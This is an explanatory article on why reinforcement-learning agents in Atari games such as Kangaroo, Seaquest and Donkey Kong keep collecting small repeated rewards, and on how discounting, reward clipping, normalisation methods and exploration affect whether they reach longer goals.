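# Why reinforcement-learning agents chase small, frequent rewards and neglect multi-step goals, and what intrinsic rewards and hierarchy change

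## What the failure is and the terms needed to describe it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as points in a game, and designers use it to represent a task they want the agent to complete. In a common failure, the agent keeps collecting a small reward that it can get quickly and never completes the longer task.

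The Atari game Kangaroo is a clear case. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive, and she can punch monkeys for points along the way. Trained agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead of climbing. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do this because punching brings in more reward overall than climbing up to save the joey. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in Seaquest, where agents keep shooting until their submarine runs out of oxygen, and counts Donkey Kong among the games with the same kind of trap.

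A reward loop is a short behaviour, such as punching, that an agent can repeat to collect a small reward each time. A composite objective is a goal that the agent reaches only by completing several steps in order, most of which earn no reward. The game goal is what the player is supposed to achieve according to the game's manual, as distinct from the score.

### What the three games pay for

In Kangaroo, points come from punching monkeys and picking up bonus fruit, and the final score also depends on the time left. The Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo*, the documentation page that researchers use, combines score and rescue in one goal, which is to "score as many points as you can" while helping the mother rescue her baby. Punching is the near, repeatable reward, and it takes one button press next to a monkey. The rescue takes much longer. The route, which Delfosse and colleagues wrote into a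 reward function to guide their own agents, runs right along the bottom floor, left along the second, right along the third and left along the top, with a climb between floors. Monkeys throw coconuts at the kangaroo, other coconuts fall from above, and she has three lives. The documentation lists no points for climbing a ladder.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. According to the Farama Foundation's page on the game, a shark or enemy submarine is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50, with a bonus for any oxygen left on surfacing. A first load of six divers is therefore worth 300 points, as much as fifteen sharks, plus the bonus. The values rise as the player keeps surfacing with full loads, up to 90 points for a shark or enemy submarine and 1,000 for a diver, so a late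 load can be worth 6,000.

Shooting is the near reward here. The long task is to find six divers among the enemies, watch the oxygen and surface in time. Even refilling the oxygen can depend on an earlier step. Under the rules Ye and colleagues wrote for their agent, the submarine goes up for air only with at least one diver aboard. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that fetching a single swimmer takes planning far beyond one second, while one of their search programs could look ahead only about a third of a second.

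In Donkey Kong, Mario climbs a set of ramps towards a captive princess while barrels roll down at him. On a second screen he has to remove rivets, and the game then alternates between the two. The scoring table in the manual, available online as Atari Online's *donkey kong atari 2600 game instructions manual* (2021), gives these values:

- 100 points for jumping over a barrel or fireball
- 100 points for eliminating a rivet
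- 800 points for smashing a barrel or fireball, which Mario can do only while he holds a hammer
- a bonus on each screen that starts at 5,000 points and counts down as he plays

Jumping barrels earns a quick reward that the agent can collect repeatedly, while climbing to the top takes many steps. The full bonus for reaching the top is worth fifty jumps, but an agent that climbs slowly gets less of it.

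The long task earns many points in at least two of these games, Seaquest and Donkey Kong. In those games, an agent that only shoots or only jumps gives up score as well as missing the game's goal, provided it could have learned the longer behaviour. Kangaroo is less clear, because the result depends heavily on how large the reward for the rescue is relative to the reward for punches.

### State, action, policy, reward, return and value

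Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step t, the agent is in a state, S_t, which describes the current situation in enough detail to determine what can happen next. For an Atari agent, the last few screens usually stand in for the state. The agent takes an action, A_t, such as moving left or pressing the button. The environment responds with a reward, R_{t+1}, and a new state, S_{t+1}. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

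The return adds up the rewards that follow a given moment. Most agents use the discounted return, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-1} R_{t+i}$$

If γ is 0.9 and the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 5, with nothing afterwards, the return is 0.81 × 5, or 4.05. If γ is 1, rewards are not discounted, and the return from the start of a game is the final score.

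An action's value, q_π(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. An action can earn less immediate reward than another and still have a higher value. In Kangaroo, a punch earns points at once and a step towards the ladder earns nothing, but the step may have the higher value if there is enough reward at the top. In that case, an agent with accurate values for a good policy would choose the step. But an agent has to estimate those values from its own experience, and one that has never reached the joey has no experience of the reward for rescuing it.

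Two learning algorithms are common in the Atari literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate action values and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than the agent's value estimate. Both kinds of agent must also explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that looks best.

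### Dense and sparse rewards, and rewards from inside the agent

A reward is dense if it arrives often and sparse if it arrives rarely. Sparse rewards are hard to find by accident. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door just to leave the first room. When a reward arrives late, it is also hard to tell which actions earned it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Skiing, where the agent loses points for every moment that passes but gets the large reward for skiing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run.

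Dense rewards speed up learning but also make loops possible. Kangaroo is hard to classify as dense or sparse because points come often, but those that depend on the rescue come only after a long climb. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, put both Kangaroo and Seaquest in a class of games with a "score exploit", where simple ε-greedy exploration finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the stated objective. They call their classification rough. In Seaquest, the rising value of divers gives some reason to doubt that ignoring them maximises the score.

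All the rewards so far are extrinsic, meaning that the task supplies them. Intrinsic rewards come from the agent's own system. An intrinsic reward may be a bonus for seeing something new, which shrinks as it becomes familiar, or a reward for reaching a subgoal such as the next ladder. Intrinsic rewards give the agent something to learn from during long stretches in which the task gives no reward. They also change what the agent is maximising, so they can introduce new loops.

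The other common remedy is hierarchy. An option is a skill that lasts several steps, with its own policy and a rule for when it ends. A high-level controller, also called a meta-controller, manager or meta-policy, chooses which option or subgoal to pursue, and the option's policy chooses the individual moves. For Donkey Kong, Ye and colleagues trained three options separately, one to climb, one to use the hammer and one to jump barrels, and wrote logical rules for choosing among them. Hierarchy can reduce a task of many hundreds of button presses to a short sequence of choices for the controller. But the controller still has to choose well, and if it learns from the same score, it can learn to choose the fighting option every time.

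### Why researchers study this in Atari games

Most of the evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in a 2012 paper. The software runs games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, in an emulator and turns each one into a reinforcement-learning problem. The agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and can send any of 18 joystick and button combinations. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. An episode is one full play-through, from a reset until the game ends. *AtariBench* (2026) builds on ALE to test a newer kind of agent, models that take in both images and text.

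Atari games are useful for studying reward loops mainly because researchers can record the score and progress toward the game's goal separately. The reward signal carries only the score, but the console's 128 bytes of memory hold other facts about the game, such as where the player is. In their 2016 work on exploration, Bellemare and colleagues read the current room in Montezuma's Revenge from a single memory location while hiding the memory from the agent. The tool OCAtari works out the position of each object on the screen from the memory values, as *PoE-World* (2025) explains. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the games so that object positions are available directly. With tools like these, a researcher can report both how many points an agent scored in Kangaroo and which floor it reached. In many tasks outside games, the reward is the only measure of success, so a loop can be mistaken for good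 performance.

It also helps that independent companies designed the games for human players, so nobody chose the point values to trap or help a learning algorithm. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, count this freedom from experimenters' bias among the reasons to use Atari games. They also warn that the score alone may not indicate progress, since in some games an agent can maximise it by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people consider the main goal. The score was still the most common measure of performance, and they used it themselves.

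The rules of the same game can differ between experiments. The current default version of Kangaroo repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, regardless of what the agent chose, to stop it from memorising a sequence of moves. Some older versions do not. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, Kangaroo and Donkey Kong restart the first level once the agent finishes it, so the rescue is also a repeatable source of reward, though it takes much longer to repeat than the punch.

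### Three faults that look the same from outside

An agent that repeatedly punches monkeys could be doing so for any of three reasons. We can tell these reasons apart by comparing a policy that keeps punching with one that pursues the game's goal.

The reward itself may be wrong. In that case, the looping policy earns a higher total reward even without discounting, so an agent that learns perfectly will still loop. Researchers call this reward misspecification, meaning that the best policy under the stated reward is not the one the designer wants.

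Alternatively, achieving the game goal may earn the higher score, but the training setup alters the reward so that the loop earns more. Discounting can do this by shrinking later rewards, and reward clipping can do it by limiting every reward to a fixed range, usually −1 to 1. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally train on the discounted sum of rewards, although researchers judge them on the undiscounted score. An agent can therefore do well on its training objective and still get a low reported score.

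The last possibility is that the game goal is worth more even under the altered reward, but the agent fails to find a policy that reaches it. It may never complete the climb by chance, or may complete it so rarely that it learns mostly from the frequent punches.

Researchers do not always agree on which fault they are looking at. Delfosse and colleagues present Kangaroo as a case of the first fault, an ill-defined reward. Ye and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, write of agents that over-exploit early rewards, which suggests that the agents missed a better policy that was available. The first description calls for changing the reward, while the second might call for leaving the reward alone and helping the agent explore or giving it subgoals. But if the loop really is the policy that earns the most reward, an agent that explores better may only find it sooner.

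## How discounting and reward clipping favour small, frequent rewards

Discounting and reward clipping can make an agent prefer a loop of small, frequent rewards even when the game gives more reward for reaching its goal. The reward for the goal often comes late and in one large sum, and discounting shrinks late rewards while clipping caps large ones.

### When a reward loop beats a distant goal

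Suppose an agent can either repeat a loop that pays r points every k steps or work towards a goal that pays R points after T steps. The loop's rewards arrive after k steps, 2k steps, 3k steps and so on, so its discounted value is a geometric series:

$$V_{\text{loop}} = r\gamma^{k} + r\gamma^{2k} + r\gamma^{3k} + \dots = \frac{r\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}$$

The value of the goal depends on what happens after the agent reaches it. If the goal pays once and ends the game, it is worth γ^T R. If the game then sets the same task again, the agent can collect R every T steps, and the goal is worth Rγ^T/(1−γ^T). (These formulas apply one more factor of γ to every reward than the definition of the return given earlier. That changes all the values in the same proportion and does not affect the comparison.)

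The agent does better to pursue the goal when R is large enough:

$$\text{one-time goal: } R > \frac{V_{\text{loop}}}{\gamma^T} \qquad\qquad \text{repeatable goal: } R > V_{\text{loop}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{\gamma^T}$$

An Atari agent might be able to either repeat a loop that gives 1 point every 10 steps or pursue a goal 300 steps away. Atari agents usually choose an action every four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the loop gives a point every two-thirds of a second and the goal takes 20 seconds to reach.

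| Discount factor γ | Value of the loop | A repeatable goal must pay more than | A one-time goal must pay more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 183 | 193 |
| 0.999 | 99 | 35 | 134 |
| 0.9999 | 999 | 30 | 1,030 |
| approaching 1 | no limit | 30 | no limit |

The goal takes as long as thirty rounds of the loop, which give 30 points in total, so repeating the goal gives a higher long-run score if it is worth more than 30 points. At γ = 0.99, however, a reward 300 steps away is discounted to about 5% of its value, and the goal must be worth 183 points to match the loop. If it is worth 100, repeating it earns more than three times as many points per minute as the loop, but an agent that perfectly maximises discounted reward will still choose the loop.

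A higher discount factor fixes this for a repeatable goal. As γ approaches 1, the better choice becomes the one with the higher average reward per step, which is R/T for the goal and r/k for the loop. Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, cite a classic result that there is a critical discount factor below 1, above which the best discounted policy also earns the highest average reward. They warn that this critical factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. In the example, a repeatable goal worth 40 points needs a γ of about 0.998, and one worth 31 needs about 0.9998.

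A one-time goal is different because the agent receives no more rewards after reaching it. A more patient agent counts more of the loop's endless future rewards, so it gives up more by finishing. As γ rises, the reward needed to make the goal worth pursuing falls at first, reaches a minimum of about 80 points near γ = 0.997, and then grows without limit. If a one-time goal is worth less than 80 points, the agent therefore prefers this loop at every discount factor. If the agent could return to the loop after reaching the goal, it would give up only thirty rounds, and the thresholds would be the same as for a repeatable goal.

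An agent's return normally includes only rewards from the current episode, even if a new game starts at once, so a rescue that ends the episode is a one-time goal. If the first level restarts within the same episode, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the agent can repeat the rescue. A higher discount factor could then help the agent choose the rescue over the loop, provided the rescue gives more reward per step.

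Discounting can also reverse a choice between two single rewards. Jarboui and Akakzia describe a maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and 0.9 in the other. From some starting points, the best policy at γ = 0.99 leads to the smaller reward. The larger reward is worth less if it takes 11 more steps to reach, ignoring a penalty that the maze also contains. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) gives an example from the Atari game Bowling. The score arrives about 100 frames after the player releases the ball, and a spare (knocking down all ten pins in two throws) delays it by another 100 frames. With γ = 0.96, an agent does better to knock down nine pins every time than to bowl spares.

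### What time limits and the risk of dying change

Real games end, which caps the loop's total reward, so a one-time goal needs a smaller reward to exceed that total. Without discounting, the example loop earns 2,700 points in a 30-minute game and 100 points in a game of 1,000 steps, and the goal must be worth more than that to be the better choice. If the game is shorter than 300 steps, the agent cannot reach the goal.

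A constant risk of dying has the same effect as discounting. If each step ends the game with probability p, the agent survives to collect a reward t steps away with probability (1−p)^t, and it behaves as if its discount factor were γ(1−p). An undiscounted agent that faces a 1% risk at every step weighs near and distant rewards the same way as an agent with γ = 0.99 and no risk of dying. Raising the discount factor therefore does little to make an agent that often dies value distant rewards more.

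The path to the goal may also be riskier than the loop. If half of all attempts to reach a one-time goal end the game and the loop is safe, the reward for the goal has to be twice as large, or about 386 points at γ = 0.99.

Training software can add to this risk by ending an episode when the agent loses a life, even though the game would continue. Many researchers use this setting. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, point out that it makes agents risk averse, because losing a life cuts off all future reward. In Kangaroo, an agent that lost one of its three lives to a coconut would also lose everything it could have earned with the other two. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that the setting is off by default in two popular software libraries and on in two others, and that it can change scores considerably.

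### What reward clipping does

DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1 so that it can train on many Atari games with the same settings. Reward sizes differ widely between games, and larger rewards produce larger changes to the neural network at each update. A learning rate that suits Pong, where each point is worth 1, can be far too high for a game with rewards in the thousands.

Clipping also changes the task. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) note in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if all non-zero rewards are larger than one, clipping makes the agent maximise how often rewards arrive, regardless of their size. Pohlen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified one-throw game of Bowling, where after clipping any throw that hits at least one pin earns the same reward as a strike.

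In the worked example, clipping leaves the loop's reward at 1 and reduces the goal's reward to 1, whether it was 35 or 35,000. At γ = 0.99, the loop is then worth 183 times as much as a repeatable goal. The ratio falls to thirty as γ approaches 1. The agent still chooses the loop even if its designer raises γ or the goal's reward, which makes clipping harder to correct from outside than discounting.

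How much clipping shrinks a reward depends on the reward's size and on how many steps the game takes to add it to the score. In Donkey Kong, the bonus for reaching the top is worth up to fifty times as much as jumping a barrel. If the game adds the bonus in a single step, clipping reduces it to 1, the same as one jump. If the game adds it over many steps, each step that adds points can count as 1, so the agent receives more of the bonus.

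van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, observed the effect in Ms. Pac-Man. The player eats pellets for a few points each and can sometimes eat ghosts for up to 1,600. Clipping turns both rewards into 1, and the agent that van Hasselt and colleagues trained this way cared no more about ghosts than about pellets. An agent that learned from the real points actively hunted ghosts and scored 4,964 on average, against 2,711 for the clipped agent.

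Removing the clipping usually fails because a few very large rewards can then dominate training. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated robots. Capping the part of the reward that depends on speed made value estimates much more accurate and restored much of the performance in settings where the uncapped reward had failed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep training stable without making large and small rewards equal.

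### How Pop-Art normalises returns

Pop-Art, the method van Hasselt and colleagues used for the ghost-hunting agent, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the values that the network has to learn. Each update has four steps:

1. The agent computes a target, Y, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state.
2. It updates a running mean μ and a running average ν of the squared targets, using a small step size β. These give the standard deviation σ:

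$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

3. The network outputs a normalised value n, and the agent recovers the real value as σn + μ. A change in μ and σ would alter every real value at once, so the algorithm adjusts the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer to cancel the change:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

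4. The network then learns from the normalised target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

For example, if μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 0.5, the real value is 5. If large rewards then move μ to 20 and σ to 50, the adjusted last layer outputs −0.3, and 50 × (−0.3) + 20 is still 5. The agent's estimates stay the same, and the numbers the network has to fit stay moderate. Rescaling does not change which action has the highest value, so a ghost is still worth more than a pellet.

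van Hasselt and colleagues compared the two methods on 57 Atari games, using a variant of DQN called Double DQN and 200 million frames of training per game. They converted the results to human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points in its favour, while the mean difference was 34 points, because some games changed dramatically in each direction.

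| Game | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, real rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 12,992 | 13,150 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 16,453 | 10,932 |
| Time Pilot | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

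In Kangaroo, restoring the real rewards made almost no difference to the score. Both agents scored more than four times as high as the human tester, but the scores don't show whether either agent climbed to the joey. In Seaquest, restoring the real rewards lowered the score by a third, even though the game gives increasingly large rewards for rescuing divers. Clipping is not the only obstacle to the long task in these two games.

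Removing reward clipping can expose the effect of discounting, as it did in the game Time Pilot. The Pop-Art agent, trained on unclipped rewards, learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute part of the difference to discounting. Both agents used γ = 0.99, so they optimised only for rewards within about a dozen seconds, and the mothership's large reward was the best choice over that period.

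Normalisation matters more when a single agent learns many games, because games with large rewards can dominate its training. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games. With Pop-Art normalisation, its median human-normalised score was 110.7% with clipped rewards and 107.0% with unclipped rewards. Without Pop-Art, the score was 59.7% with clipped rewards and 0.3% with unclipped rewards.

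Pop-Art can therefore make real rewards usable, but learning from them does not always produce higher scores. Hessel and colleagues (2019) tested a different type of agent on the same games and found that it did significantly better overall with clipping than with Pop-Art. They suggest that collecting rewards often is a good strategy in many Atari games. In a few, such as Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck with a poor policy and Pop-Art scored much higher. Clipping can therefore come out ahead on a benchmark that averages over many games, even though it does serious harm in some of them.

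### Compressing values

Pohlen and colleagues took another approach, which compresses large values more than small ones. They used the function

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + 0.01z$$

which turns a value of 100 into about 10 and a value of 10,000 into about 199. The network learns compressed values. To compute a new target, the agent takes the compressed value of the next state, reverses the compression, applies the discount, adds the real reward and compresses the result:

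$$\text{target} = h\!\left(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}\!\left(\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\right)\right)$$

This formula is a transformed version of the Bellman target, the standard rule for computing a state's value from the value of the next one. Since h always increases, a larger value stays larger after compression. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the transformation does not change the best policy in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

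When outcomes are uncertain, compression can favour small, safe rewards. Suppose one action always leads to 40 points, while another leads to 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The second action is worth 50 points on average, but its average compressed value is about 5.0, against 5.8 for the first. A dangerous climb towards a large reward is a similar gamble, and the current version of Kangaroo adds to the uncertainty by randomly repeating actions.

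Pohlen and colleagues combined compression with a discount factor of 0.999 and recordings of an expert human player. Their best agent beat the average human in 40 of 42 games. In Kangaroo it scored 48,599, compared with 36,300 for the expert and 1,416 for an earlier agent they had built on. That score is far above those in the Pop-Art experiment, but the recordings make it hard to say how much of the gain came from the high discount factor or from the unclipped rewards. In a test on six games, including Kangaroo and Seaquest, the agent performed significantly worse without compression, and replacing compression with Pop-Art also gave worse results overall.

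Pop-Art and value compression can both fail when a task's rewards are small at first and much larger later. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis, in which the agent has to score 10 points in Pong before it moves on to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. The Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress past the Pong stage. This was probably because, once it had found the large rewards, it divided everything by a large number, which made the Pong rewards too small to learn from. It then played Pong too badly to reach Atlantis again. An agent with compressed values did somewhat better. When Dann and Thangarajah reduced the difference in reward size between the two stages, the compressed agent coped with rewards that grew about 100 times larger, and Pop-Art with rewards that grew about 10 times larger.

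Their own solution, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into several parts. The first part covers the first point, the next covers the following 2 points, then 4, 8 and so on, and each part records the fraction of its range that the reward fills. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, followed by zeros. The agent learns a separate value for each part and adds them up, weighted by the size of each range, to choose an action. Small rewards therefore keep their influence on learning after large ones appear. Spectral DQN got much further in Ponglantis than the other two agents. Across six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both agents in three and lost to the compressed agent in one.

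### Why a higher discount factor can hurt learning

None of these methods removes discounting. Agents often learn worse when γ is close to 1, even though the worked example suggests that setting it there would fix the problem for repeatable goals. Hessel and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with a chain of nine states. The agent starts in the middle and can move left or right. A move left gives a reward of −1, and a move right gives a reward of 2d/9, where d is the distance from the left end. The episode stops at either end, and reaching the right end adds a reward of 9. The agent earns the most per step by heading straight for the right end. The agent they tested learned to do this well with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9, and did worse with lower or higher ones.

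At very high discount factors, part of the problem is a reward loop in the chain. Near the right end, moving left loses 1 point and moving back gains more than 1, so the agent can step back and forth indefinitely for a small net gain each time. Finishing gives a large reward, but only once, because it ends the episode. With these rewards, the loop becomes more valuable than finishing at a γ of roughly 0.98. However, the agent already performed poorly at 0.95, where finishing is still the best policy, so the objective cannot explain the whole decline.

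The rest comes from the difficulty of estimating values far into the future. With a higher discount factor γ, the return includes many more later rewards, each of which depends on chance and on the agent's exploratory actions, so value estimates are noisier. The values of neighbouring states also become harder to tell apart. When a single reward lies ahead, moving one step closer raises the value by about 1% at γ = 0.99 but by only 0.1% at γ = 0.999, and small errors in the network can hide this difference. Pohlen and colleagues could train at γ = 0.999 only by adding a penalty for updates that changed the value of the next state. Without the penalty, their agent learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed.

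The same trade-off appears outside games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. Larger discount factors helped them plan further ahead but made learning less stable. On the 57 Atari games, Hessel and colleagues found that an agent trained without discounting did very badly overall. Bowling was one of the few exceptions, where it beat some of the best agents of the time.

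### Learning the discount factor

An agent can also adjust its discount factor, γ, as it trains. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes a method in which the agent repeatedly updates its policy on one batch of experience using the current γ, then measures how well the new policy does on a second batch using a fixed reference discount factor, γ′. Because the update is a differentiable function of γ, the algorithm can calculate whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have given a better result, and it moves γ in that direction.

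Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, starting each test episode from a position that a human player had reached. With a fixed γ of 0.99, the median human-normalised score was 144%, and raising γ to 0.995 increased it to 212%. Learned discount factors gave 233% with a reference of 0.99 and 268% with a reference of 0.995. The small manual change from 0.99 to 0.995 accounted for a large part of the gain. This fits the worked example, where the same change reduces the reward a repeatable goal needs from 183 points to 68.

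The method still evaluates results using the reference γ′, so if γ′ is too short-sighted, nothing steers the method towards a distant goal. Hessel and colleagues therefore used undiscounted returns as the reference in 2019. In the nine-state chain, their agent lowered its discount factor from 0.95 and matched the best fixed setting. In Atari, the method did slightly better than a hand-tuned discount factor, and the horizons it learned varied widely between games. The horizon, commonly measured as 1/(1−γ), is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. It rose to nearly 1,000 steps or more in games such as Robotank and Bank Heist, and fell during training in others. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes a later system that learned the entire update target. It started slowly but overtook a standard agent over 16 billion frames.

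A learned discount factor can lengthen a horizon that is too short, but it cannot restore the differences in reward size that clipping removes. If the punch and the rescue each earn a clipped reward of 1, every choice of γ still favours the punch.

### What agents use now

Reward clipping and a fixed discount factor remain common in Atari research. In 2025, Castro described clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 as part of the usual Atari setup. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) converts every reward to −1, 0 or 1 during training but reports the real game score. *AdaGamma* (2026) notes that most deep reinforcement-learning methods still use a fixed discount factor. In 2021, Dann and Thangarajah described value compression as the dominant method among large Atari agents that learn from unclipped rewards. Their examples include Agent57, which also chooses among several discount factors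 as it trains.

The mismatch between discounted training and undiscounted scores also remains, and Castro recommends that papers state the discount factor for each. How far ahead an agent looks also depends on how long each decision lasts, because γ applies once per decision. The agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* act once every 16 frames instead of the usual four. At γ = 0.99, a reward 20 seconds away keeps 47% of its value for an agent that acts every 16 frames, but 5% for one that acts every four.

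Several recent proposals let the horizon vary. *AdaGamma* makes the discount factor depend on the state. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) combines several horizons so that an agent can adapt when its task changes. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) trains an agent to learn separate values for several discount factors and mix them, weighting each set by a measure of confidence in the current state. The method improved results most on two control tasks with delayed rewards, MountainCar and Acrobot, and very little on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole. These tasks are much simpler than Atari games. The confidence measure also depends on the size of the rewards, so the method would still need a way to handle games whose rewards differ greatly in scale.

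## How early rewards stop an agent from finding better ones

An agent can settle for a small reward even when the distant goal is worth more under its training objective, after discounting. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) built an example small enough to check exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner. Two pits, each four steps from the start, also end the episode. The agent normally loses 10 points for entering a pit, but Jueng changed the pits so that it would earn 5. Each ordinary step subtracts 0.1 points, and the discount factor is 0.95.

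From the start, the eight-step walk to the goal is worth 6.38 points and the walk to a pit about 4.0, yet the agent learned to walk into a pit in all ten training runs. When Jueng raised the pit's reward from 5 to 20, the agent still walked into a pit, but this was now the best choice, as it is whenever the pit's reward is above 7.77. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and Jueng at first mistook the 5-point case for a faulty reward. Telling them apart requires calculating the best policy. Nobody can do that for a full Atari game, which helps explain why researchers describe the failure in Kangaroo differently.

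### How the first reward takes over

Jueng's agent uses Q-learning, the method that DQN extends with a neural network. It keeps a table with a value for every action in every cell and updates one entry after each step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right)$$

The learning rate α, 0.3 by default, sets how far each update moves the old value towards the new estimate. The agent reaches a pit first because the pits are closer. That first fall raises the value of the move into the pit from 0 to 1.5, and the agent then prefers that move whenever it stands beside the pit. Next, the preceding move gains value, and soon every move along a path from the start to the pit has a positive value.

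The agent still acts at random 30% of the time, choosing among four possible moves, so it makes any particular move that doesn't look best only 7.5% of the time. If it needs four such moves in a row to get past the pits, it succeeds about three times in 100,000 attempts. In Jueng's runs, every training episode ended in a pit.

Agents that adjust their policy directly, as PPO does, have a similar problem, because they learn only from what they try. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the mathematics for an agent that learns two tasks at once, succeeding at them with probabilities J₁ and J₂. When the tasks share nothing, success at each grows at a rate proportional to J²(1−J)². A task that the agent completes 1% of the time therefore improves about 640 times more slowly than one it completes half the time. When the tasks share a parameter in the network, they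 also interfere. With g₁ = J₁(1−J₁) and g₂ = J₂(1−J₂), success at the first task changes at this rate:

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2)$$

If the agent succeeds at the first task 5% of the time and at the second 30% of the time, the right-hand side is negative. The agent gets worse at the first task while it improves at the second, so it later has to relearn the first from a lower level. In the simulations, learning almost stopped for a stretch in a fifth of the runs. These stretches disappeared when the tasks had separate networks or when the training data came from uniformly random actions. The agent in this model eventually learns both tasks. But punching and climbing compete for the same time, which should make climbing harder to recover.

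How long an agent stays stuck depends on the update rule. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a one-state problem in which a badly initialised policy favoured an inferior action for about 8 million updates before it escaped. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its choices, made the escape much faster.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that some learning rules can trap an agent permanently. This can happen when repeating an action makes the alternatives unlikely too quickly. Suppose that after t repetitions the chance of trying anything else is 1/(t+1)². The agent then has a 50% chance of never trying anything else again. If the chance is instead 1/(t+1), the agent is certain to try something else eventually.

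### The odds of finishing a long sequence by chance

Suppose a goal requires n correct actions in a row, and exactly one of k actions is correct each time. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 1/kⁿ. An agent that uses ε-greedy exploration succeeds with probability (ε/k)ⁿ if the correct action never has the highest estimated value. The table gives the average number of attempts before the first success.

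| Length of sequence | 2 actions, fully random | 2 actions, ε = 0.1, near reward looks best | 18 actions, fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 million | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| 20 | 1 million | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |

With two actions to choose from, an agent that has learned nothing finds a particular ten-step sequence after about a thousand attempts. Once it has learned to prefer a nearby reward in the other direction, finding the same sequence takes about ten trillion attempts. Mistakes matter less in real games, because many routes lead to the same place and a player can correct a wrong move, but a climb in Kangaroo also takes far more than 20 decisions.

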